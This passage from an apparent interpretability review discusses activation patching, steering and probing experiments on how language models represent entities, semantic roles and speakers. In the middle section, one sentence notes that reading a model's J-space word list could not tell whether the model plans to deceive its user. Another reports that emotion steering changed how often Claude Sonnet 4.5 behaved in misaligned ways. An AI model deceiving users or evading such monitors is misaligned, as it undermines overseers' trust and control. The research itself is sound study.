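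RAVEL has the cities and questions needed for this test, but Huang and colleagues report averages over all sources, so their scores do not show how two cities in the same country compare.

A second test can show whether the model stores the continent separately or recomputes it from the country. The experimenter runs "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the country subspace of the Paris activation with Tokyo's and the continent subspace with Nairobi's. The model should answer "Africa" if later layers use the stored continent, and "Asia" if they work it out from the country. DAS allows swaps from several sources at once, but RAVEL and MIB use only one source at a time in their city experiments, so neither includes this test.

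RAVEL provides indirect evidence that Llama-2-7B probably has some information about a city's continent, separate from its country, by layer 16. MDAS's continent subspace changed the continent in 69.2 per cent of swaps on new cities and left other attributes unchanged in 92.1 per cent. If the model always derived the continent from the country after layer 16, no swap at that layer could change one without the other.

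Mueller and colleagues had a similar problem with addition. They looked for a site in Llama-3.1-8B that stores whether the units digits produce a carry, as in 17 + 25. The search seemed to succeed in the middle layers when the source and base differed only in the carry. But in those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer. The result no longer held on random pairs, where the carry did not determine the tens digit, so the subspace they had found probably held the tens digit rather than the carry.

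### Separating a name from its bearer

Replacing the whole activation vector at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo" also transfers the name. If every answer then changes, the activation might represent the city itself, or only the word "Tokyo", which later layers use to look up facts.

One remedy is to add a question about the city's name, such as its first letter. With Paris as base and Tokyo as source, swapping a site that carries only facts about the city should give "Japan" and "P", while swapping one that carries only spelling should give "France" and "T". Swapping the whole vector should give "Japan" and "T", which again is consistent with the vector representing either the city or the word. The useful test is therefore to look for a subspace that gives "Japan" and "P" together when swapped. RAVEL's questions about cities do not include spelling.

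Its questions about verbs come closer, because the past tense depends mainly on a word's form and the definition on its meaning. On new prompts, DAS's subspace for the past tense had a cause score of 93.3 and an isolation score of 8.7. The past tense and the singular form share a stem, so a swap that turns "kicked" into "sealed" will naturally turn "kicks" into "seals". The low isolation score therefore doesn't show that the subspace carries the whole word. The subspace for the definition scored 36.5 for cause and 69.5 for isolation. This is weak evidence that a swap can change a word's meaning without changing its form, since most of the swaps did not change the definition.

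DAS can also separate a name from a role, at least partly. Wang and colleagues found that four attention heads in GPT-2 small carry both a repeated name and its position. Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for the two signals within the heads' outputs and measured how far the resulting scores were from the predicted ones. The average squared error was 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, compared with 2.82 and 2.45 when they assigned whole heads to each signal. The remaining errors are large, so the separation is far from complete.

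### Two names for one person

A stronger test uses a person with two names. Both texts here are invented.

Base: "Mark Twain owns a kite. Jane Austen owns a drum. Leo Tolstoy owns a flute. What does Leo Tolstoy own?"

Source: "Jane Austen owns a rope. Samuel Clemens owns a lamp. Leo Tolstoy owns a lens. What does Samuel Clemens own?"

Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain's real name. The experimenter patches the last token, in a layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the site represents the man, the model should match him to "Mark Twain" in the base text and answer "kite". If it represents only the name "Samuel Clemens", that name doesn't appear in the base text. The model should then keep the answer "flute" or, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found when a name was missing, fall back on list position and answer "drum". If the patch copies the answer itself, the model should answer "lamp".

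Unlike in the captain example, the model has to connect the two texts through its own knowledge, so the name as written can't explain the answer "kite". The site might still carry a preferred name, if the model converts "Samuel Clemens" to "Mark Twain" before the patch. The test also needs a control without a patch, in which the base text ends by asking what Samuel Clemens owns and the model must answer "kite". Otherwise, a failed patch may only mean that the model did not connect the two names. Neither RAVEL nor MIB includes a test of this kind.

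### Two people with one name

The reverse case keeps the name and changes the person, so the patch cannot change the answer by bringing in a different name. The base is "The president in 2003 was George Bush. His vice president was", and the source is "The president in 1990 was George Bush." The experimenter replaces the base's activation at "Bush" with the source's. The answer should change from Dick Cheney to Dan Quayle, who served under the elder Bush, if the activation carries the individual, and stay the same if it carries only the name.

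A site with no influence would also leave the answer unchanged, so the experimenter needs a second source about a different person, such as "The president in 1995 was Bill Clinton." If patching from this source changes the answer to Al Gore and the first patch changes nothing, the site affects the answer but does not distinguish the two Bushes. But later words in the base can still draw on "2003", which may override the patch unless the experimenter blocks attention to the date.

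"Dan Quayle" would not be conclusive either, because the activation might carry the year 1990 rather than the elder George Bush. Other sources can identify him without a date, for example "Barbara's husband was George Bush". If sources that describe him differently all produce Quayle, the year cannot be the explanation.

RAVEL and MIB don't run this test either. Sun and colleagues use a shared name in one example, the prompt "Springfield is a city in the country of". But most well-known Springfields are in the United States, so the answer doesn't show which of them, if any, the activation represents.

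## Steering tests of who did what to whom

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" describe the same two people and the same kind of event, and differ only in which person is the agent (the one who acts) and which is the grammatical patient (the one acted on). The pair is a strict test of whether a site represents roles, because a site that carries only the concepts "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" would carry the same information for both sentences.

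A model that added up one vector per concept would have this problem, since the order of a sum does not matter:

doctor + nurse + treat = nurse + doctor + treat

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys ways in which a network could go beyond such a "bag of features". One of them, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* adopts, multiplies each filler by its role before adding:

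doctor ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient ≠ nurse ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ patient

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If "doctor" and "agent" are both (1, 0), and "nurse" and "patient" are both (0, 1), each sentence becomes a two-by-two grid with people as rows and roles as columns. The first sentence has ones in the doctor–agent and nurse–patient cells, and the reversed sentence has them in the other two. This scheme explained over 60 per cent of the variance in three language models' activations at the full stop of sentences such as "The actor will see the chef". But those sentences were all in the active voice, so the grammatical subject was always the agent.

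Passive sentences separate a noun's role from its grammatical position. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that keeps the roles and an active version that reverses them. In four models, the overall similarity of the activations followed the grammar, whereas people's similarity judgements did not. Some attention heads tracked the roles regardless of the grammar, so the information was available but had little influence on the activation as a whole.

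### Decoding roles from a readable subspace

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether one particular part of the activation carries roles. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had defined this part, which they call the J-space. For every token in the vocabulary, they compute the direction that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. The J-space component of an activation is the best approximation to it that uses only a few of these directions, with positive weights. (The chosen directions vary between activations, so the J-space is really a family of small subspaces.)

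Each direction belongs to a token, so an experimenter can read the component as a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such a list does not show how the concepts are bound together. Dawlah and colleagues point out that this matters for monitoring a model by reading the list, because the same concepts would appear whether the model was planning to deceive its user or the user was planning to deceive the model.

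Dawlah and colleagues put three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) into four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts (such as "It was the doctor who ..."), relative clauses, and sentences about giving. They grouped the sentences into families of four, which cross a target person's role with that person's place in the sentence. They used 50 families for each combination of pair and construction, for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences.

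After each sentence, the model was to complete an answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?" The measure is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the other person's. A positive value means that the model favours the target as the agent. One example family pairs the doctor with a lawyer:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
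| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role in all four sentences, while word order changes only the size.

Before steering anything, Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to decode the target's role from the last token of the sentence. Guessing would score 0.5.

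| Model | J-space component | Random subspace of the same rank | Everything outside the J-space component | Full residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The J-space component contains less decodable information about roles than random directions do. Nonlinear probes and different training settings did not reverse this order. This result, which does not depend on any intervention, is the study's clearest evidence that the J-space mostly omits roles.

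The high scores for the full residual stream need more caution. When the probe learned from two pairs of people and had to classify the third, its accuracy fell to 0.283, well below chance. It had therefore not learned a general marker for "agent". A model that multiplies fillers by roles need not have one at the end of a sentence, since reversing the roles of the doctor and the nurse changes the activation by

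(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

For the driver and the passenger, the first factor is different. A probe trained on one pair should transfer to another only to the extent that the two pairs of people differ in similar ways. This would explain accuracy near 0.5, but not accuracy consistently below it. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this inversion to their probing setup, since it occurred in every source of activations and all three models. At the target's own token, the probes transferred weakly, with accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644 for the full residual stream.

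### The steering edit and the binding score

Dawlah and colleagues estimated a steering direction for each person in two ways. The first takes the average activation when the person is the agent and subtracts the average when the person is the patient. Measured at the end of the sentence, this direction varied too much between samples of the data to pass their stability check. The second averages gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the log-odds of the person's name. This direction was very stable, and the main steering results use it.

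The edit adds this direction to the activation at the target's token, in one layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, or subtracts it. The same edit applies to all four sentences in a family, whatever the target's role. The binding score then compares the sentences:

gap = log-odds when the target is the agent − log-odds when the target is the patient

change(edit) = gap with the edit − gap without it

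binding score = −½ × [change(push towards agent) + change(push towards patient)]

The log-odds are averaged over the two word orders. A push towards "agent" should change the log-odds little when the target is already the agent, but raise them when the target is the patient. A push towards "patient" should lower them when the target is the agent, but change them little when it is already the patient. Both pushes would then shrink the gap between the two cases, and the minus sign makes the score positive.

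Dawlah and colleagues repeated the procedure with three control directions of the same length. The non-participant control uses the direction of a person who is not in the sentence, such as a chef. The second control is a random direction. The third is estimated after scrambling the labels or gradient signs, to test for peculiarities of the data. A binding score counts as evidence only if it lies outside the range of the control scores.

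On Gemma-3-12B, the two pushes moved the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random direction moved them by −0.01. Steering therefore changed what the model reported about roles. The binding score, however, was −0.014, compared with −0.031 for the non-participant control. Gemma-3-27B-IT gave the same picture at three strengths:

| Length of the push | Average shift in log-odds | Binding score | Score with an absent person's direction |
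|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the pushes did not even produce the expected opposite shifts, and the binding score was again close to zero. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the directions steer what a model outputs about roles, but not the representation it uses to assign them.

### An equal shift leaves the score at zero

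That conclusion depends on what the binding score can detect. Suppose a model stores the doctor's role along a single direction, later layers read the role from it linearly, and the edit pushes along that direction. A push that raises the log-odds by 3 for one sentence will then raise them by 3 for every sentence. The first three rows of this table apply such pushes to the averages from the example family. The last two rows show an ideal edit that overwrites the stored role instead of adding to it.

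| Edit | Doctor is the agent | Doctor is the patient | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 | −1.69 | 10.25 | |
| Add 3 | 11.56 | 1.31 | 10.25 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 5.56 | −4.69 | 10.25 | 0 |
| Overwrite with "agent" | 8.56 | 8.56 | 0 | −10.25 |
| Overwrite with "patient" | −1.69 | −1.69 | 0 | −10.25 |

The additive pushes give a binding score of zero, even though the first push makes the model name the doctor as the agent in sentences where the doctor is the patient. Overwriting gives a score of 10.25. We would also expect a score near zero from a model that stores only a bag of concepts, so the score cannot distinguish such a model from one that stores roles linearly.

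Unequal shifts can also cancel. If a push towards "agent" raises the log-odds by 2 in agent sentences and by 4 in patient sentences, the gap shrinks by 2. If the opposite push lowers them by the same amounts, the gap grows by 2, and the average change is again zero. Because the score removes every effect that reverses when the push does, it measures only the curvature of the response. It will be positive if, for example, later layers have a ceiling on how strongly a person can count as the agent.

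The binding scores for Gemma-3-27B-IT seem to measure curvature in how the log-odds respond to the push. Each time the push doubled in length, the log-odds moved about twice as far, but the binding score grew by a factor of 4.2 and then 3.2. A smooth, slightly curved response would produce this pattern, because its linear part grows in proportion to the push and its curved part grows roughly with the square of the push. The scores therefore do not rule out a linearly stored role.

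### Whether the edit could have reached the role

The choice of token creates a second difficulty. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical through the word "doctor". Since attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, the activation at "doctor" is the same in both sentences and cannot contain the doctor's role. It can contain the role only when the doctor comes second, as in "The lawyer treated the doctor". The main steering tests changed the activation at the target's token in both word orders, and the binding score averages over them, so it includes sentences in which that token held no role to change.

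Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) also point out, in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, that the vector for "dog" entering the first layer is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". A model can therefore work out roles only by using attention to combine information from different positions. In an active sentence that begins with the target, this can happen at the verb or later.

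Dawlah and colleagues also checked the strength of a different kind of edit, which swapped the J-space coordinates for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse". To pass, the swap had to change the probability of the other name by at least 0.05. The largest change on any of the three models was 0.0048. An edit that cannot change which person the model names is unlikely to reveal how the model assigns that person a role. The check does not directly invalidate the pushes, which moved the answers on both Gemma models, but Dawlah and colleagues accept that the steering result may mean only that the edit was too weak to affect the binding.

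The same swap can work under other conditions. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the item's coordinates with another's brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54 to 70 per cent of trials. They made these swaps at every token position, whereas Dawlah and colleagues changed one token in one layer, so copies of "doctor" elsewhere may have preserved the original answer.

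Gurnee and colleagues also found that exchanges mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. This may have happened here too, since the strongest J-space tokens in the role sentences were a mix of noise and grammatical words such as "noun" and "Passive".

### Removing the J-space

Ablation does not need a direction for "agent", so it avoids the problem with the binding score. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions from a token and compared the damage on two tasks. One was the question about roles, and the other asked which person matched a professional description. Their measure is

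binding-specific deficit = share of the role margin lost − share of the recall margin lost

where a margin is the average log-odds in favour of the right answer. Removing a random subspace of the same rank served as the control.

| Model | Token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | target | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
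| Gemma-3-12B | target | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | target | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | last | 0.990 | 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The clear positive result came from Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its accuracy on roles fell by a quarter while accuracy on the professional descriptions stayed at 0.920, and the random control had almost no effect. The deficit was similar with two other versions of the lens that defines the J-space. One was the R-lens, which Dawlah and colleagues describe as organized by relations. But Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) describe it in *R-lens* as the same lens with small changes to how it computes gradients, so agreement between the versions is not independent evidence about relations.

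On Gemma-3-12B, the deficit at the target's token was almost as large, but accuracy on the professional descriptions also fell, and the two tasks were not equally difficult, as the comparison required. Dawlah and colleagues treat the results from both other models as genuine negatives because the method detected an effect in Gemma-3-27B-IT. That seems too strong, because the Gemma-3-12B result at this token is unusable rather than negative, and the method may not be equally sensitive in every model.

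The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT also does not show what the J-space stores. When the target comes first, the removed directions cannot have contained the role, although they may have contained something that later layers need to assign it. When the target comes second, they may have contained the role itself. If the damage affected only sentences where the target comes second, and the model was guessing on those, overall accuracy would be the average of 0.99 and 0.50, or about 0.745, close to the observed 0.740. Other patterns of damage could give the same average, and separate results for the two word orders would help distinguish them.

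### Changing the report or changing the role

The gradient direction has a further ambiguity. By construction, it raises the log-odds of "doctor" over the other person in answers to the role question, and the calculation pools sentences in which the doctor is the agent and sentences in which the doctor is the patient. It might therefore push the model to say "doctor", whoever did the treating. Asking who was treated, as well as who did the treating, would separate these possibilities. Suppose the sentence is "The nurse treated the doctor":

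| What the edit changes | "Who treated someone?" | "Who was treated?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | nurse | doctor |
| The tendency to say "doctor" | doctor | doctor |
| The doctor's role only | doctor or nurse | no clear answer |
| Both people's roles | doctor | nurse |

The third row follows from the filler-and-role grid. If only the doctor's role changes, from patient to agent, the event has two agents, the doctor and the nurse, and no patient. To reverse the event, an experimenter has to change both people's roles, much as Feng and Steinhardt switched the binding labels of two names together.

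Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) successfully applied a similar principle in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation, left the written text alone, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did in 80 per cent of tests in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same rank. When they kept the altered state fixed and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. The edit had therefore changed a value that the model used in later computation, not just an answer.

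A steering effect that differs between agent and patient sentences would still need a check of this kind. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a vector designed to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when it was wrong. In the example family, "doctor" starts with a probability of 0.99 when the doctor is the agent and 0.27 or less when the doctor is the patient, so a difference in the steering effect could come from these starting probabilities. Successful steering also does not identify the direction that the model itself uses, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour.

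### What a null result licenses

If steering along a direction has no measurable effect on a score, the experimenter can conclude only that this edit, at this site and strength, did not change this score by more than the measurement uncertainty. To conclude that the site does not carry the role, the experimenter also needs evidence that the same test would have detected the role if it were there.

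Steering can fail even when the information is present. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes decoded five families of facts from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with accuracies above 0.7, but steering there along the difference between average activations had no effect. Steering can also fail because the difference between the two conditions points in a different direction for each pair of examples, so no single vector approximates all the differences well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines this cause. It could easily affect roles, since swapping the doctor and the nurse requires a different change from swapping the driver and the passenger.

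Dawlah and colleagues propose a suitable positive control, which is to patch the same site with its activation from the sentence with the roles reversed and calibrate the push against the patch's effect. If the patch reverses the answer, the site matters and the size of a natural change is known. If it does not, a failed push at that site is little evidence of how the model represents roles elsewhere. In sentences that begin with the target, patching at the target's token would replace an activation with an identical one, so this control would have exposed the problem with that site.

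Patching has worked for a related kind of role. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) swapped the target and the reference object in questions about relative position, so that "Is A left of B?" became "Is B left of A?" Patching the objects' tokens in the question, or the final token in late layers, did most to recover the original answer. The result for the objects' tokens is more informative, because the final token in late layers may already hold the answer.

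The patch may need to cover several layers. In two tasks where steering worked, Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from a run in which the model performs the task correctly. This achieved less than 2 per cent of the gain from replacing the activations at that layer and all later ones. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two runs. A single-layer change of natural size could therefore fail even at a site that contributes to the answer.

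## Representations of the current entity and the current speaker

In "The doctor treated the nurse", the doctor remains the agent of that event no matter how the text continues. Other roles pass from one individual to another. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the character being described is first Alice and then Bob, and in a conversation the speaker changes at every turn. An activation that responds to Alice during her sentence may therefore represent either Alice or whichever character the text is currently describing.

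### One trait in two slots

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, examined what happens to information about one character once the text moves on to another. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight characters, in which four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the activation at every full stop in layer 45 of 64.

An ordinary probe assumes that a model encodes a trait in the same way at every token. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe drops this assumption. It has four linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share. Each character also has a router, which decides at each token how much weight to give each slot:

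prediction for a character = softmax(sum over slots of router weight × the slot's scores for the 15 traits)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the slots and routers together so that the probe predicts, at every full stop, the traits of all the characters introduced so far. Training does not specify what any slot should do.

Two slots nevertheless specialized clearly, with the current-entity slot predicting the trait of the character being described and the prior-entity slot predicting the trait of the character just before. Accuracy over all characters and tokens was 29.7 per cent with one slot, 47.0 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The current character's trait could be decoded almost perfectly, but the traits of characters further back than the previous one were much harder to decode, except for that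 of the first character in the list.

The weights of the two slots were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the direction for "the current character is patient" barely resembles the one for "the previous character is patient". The similarities between trait directions in one slot also had a correlation of only 0.34 with those in the other. A rotation would preserve these similarities, so the prior-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

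Each of these directions combines a part with a role. The part is the trait, and the role is "current" or "previous" character, which someone new fills every few sentences. A probe trained only on Alice's sentences could easily miss her trait in Bob's sentences.

### Which questions depend on which slot

Alice's trait is thus decodable at two sites, her own tokens and Bob's. To find out whether Qwen3-32B uses both, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments of 200 trials each, using short lists of six characters. The middle four sentences of one list are:

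"Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

In the first experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model who came after Alice. The answer is Bob in the base text, but David in a source text that swaps Alice's and Carol's sentences. They patched the source activations at Bob's and David's sentences into the base text in every layer. The words in these sentences are the same in both texts, but the preceding character differs. The patch moved the answer from "Bob" towards "David", so the model uses information about the previous character stored at a character's tokens. Patching only the keys, which determine where attention goes, had a larger effect than patching only the values, which determine what it brings back. This fits a model that answers by attending to the tokens marked "comes after Alice".

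The questions in the other experiments are whether any neighbours have opposite traits, whether anyone is tall, and what the tall character is called. For the question of whether anyone is tall, Alice is described as tall in the source but not in the base. For the question about the name, the source swaps Alice's and Carol's traits.

| Question | Change at the character's own tokens | Change at the next character's tokens |
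|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | answer moves to the source's | answer moves to the source's |
| Do any neighbours conflict? | no clear result | "yes" becomes more likely |
| Is anyone tall? | "yes" becomes more likely | almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | answer moves to the source's | no effect |

The model therefore uses the prior-entity slot to relate two neighbours, but not to answer a question about one character, even though the slot contains the answer. The two null results are more informative than most because changes at the same kind of site did alter the answers to the first two questions. However, they test only sufficiency. Alice's own tokens still carried her original trait while Bob's tokens received the new one, so the patches show that the slot cannot produce the answer alone, but do not exclude a small contribution.

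A behavioural test suggests that this limit affects model performance. The sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" encourage a model to link two people to the single word "food". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who did what, and much larger models regularly made mistakes, although most scored almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Bogdan and Lindsey did not intervene on these models, so it is unclear whether the models stored both links on one token or spread them over neighbouring ones.

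### Why the conflict test used steering

A patch would have given an ambiguous result for the question about conflict. Suppose the experimenter replaces the activation at "cool" in the original list with the activation at "cool" from a text where Alice is uncool. The new activation encodes that the previous character is uncool, but it may also encode a conflict, because the model could already have compared Alice with Bob in the source run. If the model's output then indicates a conflict, it may only reflect that earlier comparison. This is the problem of the copied answer again, except that the patch copies an intermediate result.

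Bogdan and Lindsey therefore steered. They averaged the activations at a character's trait word over all cases in which the previous character had a given trait, using 1,000 lists with random traits. The vector they added at "cool" was

0.1 × (average when the previous character is uncool − average when the previous character is tall)

The current character's own trait varied at random, so few of the averaged cases contained a conflict. The vector should therefore carry little besides the previous character's trait, and the model would still have to work out the conflict.

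Adding it to the MLPs' input made "yes" more likely, and subtracting it made "yes" less likely. Steering the keys and values that later tokens attend to did not have this effect. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the MLPs at Bob's tokens combine the two slots and compute the conflict there.

Steering can simply disrupt the model. With stronger vectors, the model sometimes gave Bob's trait as unknown, so Bogdan and Lindsey scaled the vectors down to a tenth. At Alice's own tokens, adding and subtracting the vector both made "yes" more likely, which suggests that steering disrupted the model. This condition therefore provides little evidence about how the model uses the current-entity slot to detect conflicts.

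### Three meanings of "speaker"

Chat models receive a conversation in a template that marks each message as coming from the system (which gives standing instructions), the user or the assistant. Developers train the model to write the assistant's turns as a default character, usually called the Assistant. A state that is active during those turns could represent that character, the assistant role in the template, or the current speaker.

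These readings lead to different predictions when the speaker changes and when the Assistant plays somebody else. Suppose an experimenter saves an activation from a turn in which the Assistant is angry and patches it into two calm conversations, in the user's turn in one and in a turn where the Assistant is playing a pirate in the other. The experimenter then asks the model who is angry.

| What the activation stands for | Patched into the user's turn | Patched into the pirate's lines |
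|---|---|---|
| "The Assistant is angry" | the Assistant | the Assistant, but not the pirate |
| "Whoever fills the assistant's turns is angry" | the Assistant | the pirate |
| "Whoever is speaking now is angry" | the user | the pirate |

Changing the speaker alone would leave the first two readings tied, and having the Assistant play a part would leave the last two tied.

Probes give some support to the last reading. Bogdan and Lindsey repeated their analysis on conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The same current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared, and neither was tied to the user or the assistant. Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier. The slots did not change even when the user and the assistant described themselves ("Me: I wake at dawn"), though the user's characters remained decodable somewhat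 longer than the assistant's.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found separate representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The present-speaker directions overlapped with directions extracted from third-person stories. This overlap would be surprising if the present-speaker directions represented only the Assistant's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering with emotion concepts changed the model's preferences and how often it behaved in misaligned ways. This is evidence that the model uses emotion concepts, but it does not by itself show whose emotion a direction represents. To determine that, an experimenter would need to change the present-speaker and other-speaker representations separately and ask about both speakers.

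### Moving the same words between turns

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (they are a different group from the one behind *Bucketing the Good Apples*). They placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message, changing only the message's role, and asked the model who had written it.

In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven of these 13 models also tended to answer "you" for the assistant's message, and none of the other 12 did. Li and colleagues then found the eight directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and exchanged only the values along those directions. This is an interchange within a subspace, as in DAS, but they computed the subspace directly from the differences between activations, whereas DAS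 learns it.

The edits were tested on six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Giving the assistant's message the values from the user version lowered the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in every case. The reverse edit made the models attribute the user's message to themselves more often, closing 65 per cent of the gap between the two messages in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning and 9 per cent in GLM-5.3-Flash. The models still gave the last number in the message correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, so the edits had not made the text unreadable.

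Li and colleagues used a guessing game to test whether the same directions matter when nobody asks who wrote a message. In the game, one message says that its writer has thought of a secret number. If the assistant wrote it, the model should wait for a guess, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. They ran the edits in nine combinations of model and instructions that passed a check set in advance. In every combination, at least one of the two edits changed the model's part in the game as predicted, and neither changed it the opposite way. Both edits worked in only four of the nine.

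Li and colleagues call their finding a self-index, but the models had not written the texts they claimed as their own. The index follows the role the template assigns, not who produced the words. It also depends partly on formatting. When the researchers removed an empty reasoning block that the template adds to the assistant's messages, the probability of "you" in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, the model still claimed 63 per cent of the assistant's messages.

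These edits test whether an activation represents the assistant's turn or the words in it, but not whether it represents the turn or the Assistant, because the Assistant speaks in every such turn. Separating those two would require a different character to speak in the assistant's turn.

### Features that the Assistant shares with its characters

Some representations change with the role the model plays. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious. The probe's classification of answers to questions about consciousness flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. The classification shifted much less after a story about a conscious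 model.

Lampinen and colleagues could not easily test whether the model uses this representation, because they measured it after the answer. In separate experiments, they found that the same steering vector could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An experimenter who calibrates a steering vector in one speaker's turn should therefore recheck its effect in another's.

Other representations seem to persist when the Assistant plays a part. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three settings in Gemma-3-4B-IT. The model replied as the Assistant, replied as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or wrote a story containing characters. They looked for features at the tokens between turns and at the pronouns "you" and "I", and kept those that were common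 and differed between settings. Features at the tokens between turns also had to survive a rewording of the prompt.

The table shows how many features two settings share. A feature counts as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half of its average in the setting where it is strongest.

| Layer | Assistant and personas | Assistant and stories | Personas and stories |
|---|---|---|---|
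| 9 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 | 14 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 | 7 |

Steering with one shared feature, in layer 17, makes the model validate the user's emotions. This feature was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies by the Assistant and by each persona. Steering with another, in layer 9, makes personas describe themselves as artificial. It was active in between 47 and 99 per cent of replies, depending on the persona. Apart from the layer 9 feature, the features for the Assistant's traits and nature were almost always inactive in stories. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where the Assistant and personas shared 45, 27 and 34 features at three depths, while the Assistant and stories shared 0, 2 and 4.

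Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of Assistant features that story characters lack. But the comparison is confounded by a difference in task. The Assistant and the personas answered emotional messages from a user, many of them identical, while the story prompts asked for a tale about an everyday object or idea. A feature for comforting a user might be inactive in stories because no user needed comfort. So part of the shared core could represent replying to somebody, whoever is replying. Other features may represent traits that several characters share, such as patience. Having the model write a story in which a character replies to the same emotional messages would help separate these possibilities.

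### What steering can show about identity

Steering four features in layer 9 made the model switch from a persona to the Assistant, which then commented on how to play the part or offered other options. Three of the four features had this effect even after the persona had replied. Danilov and colleagues also tried random directions at matched strength, and none brought out the Assistant.

Yet these four features are not mainly active when the Assistant speaks. One of them was active at the start of every story and almost nowhere else. A direction that makes the Assistant appear when it is artificially activated may not represent the Assistant in ordinary use. The interventions were also strong, at twice the feature's highest recorded activation and at every token. Danilov and colleagues accept that this takes the model outside its normal range, and they interpret the kind of effect rather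 than its size.

Suppressing a feature can also give ambiguous results. Another feature in layer 9 was active in 4 per cent of the Assistant's replies, 45 per cent of the English teacher's, nearly all of the other personas' replies and every story. Danilov and colleagues regard it as part of an "immersive simulation mode", in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing one. Suppressing it brought back the Assistant's ordinary manner. The Assistant may have been present behind the character all along, or the model may fall back on its default way of writing when something disrupts a performance.

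Danilov and colleagues leave open whether a persona is an altered form of the Assistant, a distinct speaker built partly from the same machinery, or something in between.

### Swapping the speaker while the role stays fixed

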